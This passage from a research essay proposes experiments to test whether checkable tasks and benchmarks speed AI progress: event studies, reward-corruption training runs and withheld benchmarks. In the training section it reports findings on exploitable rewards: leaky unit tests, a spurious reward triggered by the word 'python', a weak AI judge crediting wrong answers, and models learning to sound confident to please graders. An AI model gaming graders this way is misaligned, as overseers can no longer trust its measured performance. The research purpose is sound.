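Researchers should decide in advance which results would count against the thesis. With a standard error of 0.0357, an estimate of zero would have a 95% interval of about ±0.07, which would rule out an effect larger than about a sixth of the overall yearly gain. That would be strong evidence against verifiability as a major cause of faster progress, at least on work like the sampled tasks. If $\theta$ is positive at first but falls to zero once the equation includes data supply, checkable tasks do improve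 faster, but probably because they have more data. An interval from −0.1 to 0.3 would be inconclusive because it includes both zero and a large effect.

### Before and after a grader arrives

Researchers could also study tasks that become checkable or acquire a benchmark partway through the period. Suppose an insurer builds a program that grades claim decisions, and uses it to train a model. Expert-graded performance had been rising by 0.4 a year in log-odds and now rises by 0.9. Over the same dates, similar tasks without a grader go from 0.4 to 0.6. The estimated effect of the grader is

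$$(0.9 - 0.4) - (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.3$$

The comparison tasks remove any speed-up that affected all of AI, such as better chips or a new training method.

A private grader and a public benchmark often arrive together, so the study needs cases where only one of them did:

| | No public benchmark | Public benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No training grader | Comparison tasks | Attention without a grader |
| Training grader | A grader without public attention | Both |

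The insurer belongs in the bottom left cell. The Remote Labor Index is closer to the top right, because its scoring depends on human judges and nearly all of its projects are private. But a public benchmark can prompt developers to build their own graders, so a task may not stay in that cell for long. The data set therefore needs separate dates for when the benchmark was released and when developers built graders.

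Graders are harder to date than benchmarks because developers rarely say when they built or bought them. Costa's record of AI progress, which lists 144 dated events with a version and source for each, shows how to organise such data. The events include model releases, benchmark results and corrections, but not the arrival of private training graders, so a company or its suppliers would have to provide those dates.

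Researchers can still collect some data for the years before the event because many open-weight models from 2023 still run. Experts can grade those models today on a task that nobody tested in 2023. The data will have gaps because developers withdraw old closed models. The tasks should be fresh so that newer models haven't trained on them.

If expert grades start improving faster after developers build private graders, but not after researchers release benchmarks without graders, that would support a direct effect of the graders. The opposite pattern would support attention as the cause. However, neither kind of event happens at random. Developers build graders for tasks they already plan to work on, and researchers build benchmarks when models are about to get good at something. If progress had already sped up six months before the event, the event probably wasn't the cause, but the absence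 of an early speed-up doesn't prove that it was.

Training on one task can also improve performance on its comparison tasks, which would make the effect look too small. Ten tasks that get graders in the same quarter don't provide ten independent results, because one new model may raise performance on all of them at once.

### Training with better and worse rewards

Researchers can randomise verifiability in a laboratory experiment. They would choose tasks that have an accurate grader and train copies of the same model on them with the same computing power. Each copy would be randomly assigned rewards that are accurate or inaccurate, immediate or delayed, and cheap or expensive to provide. Experts would then grade each copy's work on unseen tasks without knowing which copy produced it.

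The closest experiments so far vary accuracy. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 374 basic Python problems. In their method, the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from how they score against each other. For a random share $p$ of these groups, they reversed every test result, so that passes became fails and fails became passes. If $A$ is how much better an attempt scored than the rest of its group, its average after corruption is

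$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-2p)\,A$$

When rewards are reversed in a fifth of the groups ($p=0.2$), the training signal is only 60% as strong on average, but it still points in the right direction. The model trained with correct rewards scored 89.0 out of 100 on 90 other problems. With a fifth of the groups reversed, its score was within one point of that (the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.8). With 30% reversed, it lost 2.0 points, and with 40% or more, it did much worse.

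The pattern of errors also affected the score. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for 10% of attempts one by one instead of by group, the best score was 86.4, compared with 90.0 with correct rewards. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass, the best score was 87.1 with a larger model and 70.4 with a smaller one, in a single run each.

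Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. Random errors mostly slow learning down. If a grader accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones at random, the useful signal shrinks by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* studied these in controlled arithmetic tasks, while *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used ordinary unit tests that let some wrong programs pass. The table gives results for these and two other cases, all as Gupta and Joshi report them:

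| Fault in the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Reversed rewards for 40% of maths questions | 72.0% correct, against 75.9% with correct rewards and 4.8% before training |
| A maths checker that rejects some correct answers | 51.8%, against 54.5% after repairing the rejections |
| Leaky unit tests (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026)) | Training reward rose by 8.4 points, but the score on other problems differed by only 0.2 |
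| A false reward triggered by the word "python" (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026)) | 0.6%, against 85.6% with correct rewards |

Disagreement between experts may therefore be less of an obstacle than it seems. GDPval's experts disagreed about as often as they would if each were wrong at random 18% of the time. That gives a $J$ of 0.64, so random errors at this rate would make a model learn about two-thirds as fast as it would without them. But experts' errors aren't all random, and if experts tend to prefer confident prose, a model can learn to sound confident.

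Gupta and Joshi describe something similar in medical answers that a weak AI judge graded against a list of criteria. As training went on, the judge credited answers with meeting more criteria, but the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

The verifiability thesis predicts slower learning, which final scores can hide. The experiment should therefore record how much training each copy needs to reach a given expert grade, as well as its final score.

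A study testing the claim should also compare pass-or-fail rewards with more detailed ones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) did this in a simplified setting where models learned to generate sequences. Sparse rewards couldn't take a model beyond what it could already do occasionally, but sufficiently detailed and accurate rewards taught it behaviour that had been extremely rare before training.

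To test the effect of delayed feedback, researchers could hold back each reward for a set number of training steps. By then the model would have changed, so it would get feedback on attempts it might no longer make. To test the effect of grading cost, they could give each copy of the model the same grading budget. With $10,000, one copy could get a million checks at one cent each, and another could get 500 expert reviews at $20 each.

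A developer with only 500 reviews would use them differently, though. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared two ways of using scarce checked examples. A small model trained on them directly scored 75.9% on a set of maths problems. It scored 79.3% when the examples were used to train a larger model, which then taught the small one. Each copy should therefore get the best training method for the number of reviews it has, or the experiment will exaggerate how much expensive checking slows progress.

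The computing is affordable with small models. Plesner and colleagues needed about 64 GPU-hours per run, and scores varied by roughly 1.5 points between repeated runs. Detecting a one-point difference between two rewards with 80% probability would take about 35 runs with each, or 4,500 GPU-hours in total. Expert grading would probably cost more than the computing.

If making the reward as noisy, slow and expensive as expert marking hardly reduced learning, the direct effect of verifiability on training would be too small to explain a large gap in progress. A large reduction would show that verifiability can speed up training.

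Applying either result to the leading models would be risky. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics, and none trained agents on long tasks. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a maths test after training with random rewards, nearly as much as the 29.1 points it gained with correct ones, while models from two other families improved little or got worse. The experiment therefore needs models from several families, tasks newer than the models, and some copies of the models trained with random rewards.

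Degrading a coding grader isolates the effect of the reward, because the model was still trained on a great deal of code and the task still has a right answer. The effect could be larger or smaller on work that is naturally hard to check, such as essay writing.

### Publishing half of the benchmarks

To measure the effect of attention, researchers could build tests for, say, 40 checkable and 40 hard-to-check types of task, then publish a randomly chosen half of each group. They would keep the other half secret for two years and run every major new model on all 80 tests. Experts would grade the models' work on fresh tasks of each type, so that memorised answers wouldn't help.

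If the invented gains from the causal model were real, hard-to-check tasks would gain 5 points on the withheld tests and 10 on the published ones, while checkable tasks would gain 7 and 20. Publication would therefore have added 5 points on hard-to-check tasks and 13 on checkable ones. If published and withheld tasks instead improved equally, publishing the tests would have had no measurable effect on attention.

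This study randomizes only publication, so the 2-point difference between the withheld groups could still come from data supply or commercial value. To estimate a direct effect, the study needs the same controls as the panel.

A study that randomly chooses which benchmarks to publish has to randomise whole types of task. SWE-bench Pro has public and private problems, but both sets test the same kind of coding work, so training for the public ones also helps with the private ones. Comparing scores on the two sets can reveal memorised answers, but not whether the benchmark led developers to focus on that kind of work. Even when whole types are randomised, some training will carry over from one type to another and make the effect of publication look too small.

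Developers may ignore many published tests. If publishing a benchmark adds 0.5 a year to progress when developers take it up, but they take up only one in five, the average effect is 0.1, which would be nearly impossible to detect with 80 tests. If yearly gains vary between task types with a standard deviation of 0.4, a study with 20 published and 20 withheld tests of each kind has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 within one kind. It can reliably detect a difference between the kinds only if that difference is about 0.5 or more. Building fewer, better tests and promoting the published ones with prizes would help.

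Keeping the withheld tasks secret is another practical problem, because testing a closed model means sending them to its developer's computers. The researchers would need the developer to agree not to keep the tasks or train on them. They could also promise to release all the tests after two years, which might make benchmark builders more willing to let a coin toss decide what happens to their work.

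### Cost against what each study can settle

The studies below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The order of the middle three depends on how much expert time each uses.

| Study | Main cost | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the existing data | A few weeks of analysis | Whether the verification score predicts gains on short written tasks |
| Event study | Getting dates from developers, and grading old models' work | Whether faster progress tends to follow graders or benchmarks, but not firmly what caused it |
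| Training experiment | Thousands of GPU-hours, plus expert grading | Whether better rewards speed up learning, for the models and tasks tested |
| Task panel | Thousands of hours of expert marking and about three years | Whether checkable tasks really improve faster, and by how much |
| Withheld benchmarks | Dozens of new tests, expert marking and two years of secrecy | How much progress public benchmarks cause |

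The panel can settle the most, because if there is no real gap, the other studies have nothing to explain. The training experiment comes second. It is the only design that randomises verifiability, so it gives the clearest evidence on the direct effect. The withheld benchmarks would do the same for attention but could easily be too small. The event study and the join would give the weakest evidence, although the join takes little enough work that someone should do it anyway.

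If the panel study precisely estimated no gap in progress between more and less checkable tasks, that would be evidence against every version of the thesis. If it found a gap but rewards made little difference in training, that would be evidence against Wei's law, though the broader claim could still hold because checkable tasks attract more attention. It would then be worth running the study that withholds benchmarks from publication. If publication made no difference either, the most likely explanation would be a confound such as data supply, and making a task easier to check would do little to speed up AI progress on it.
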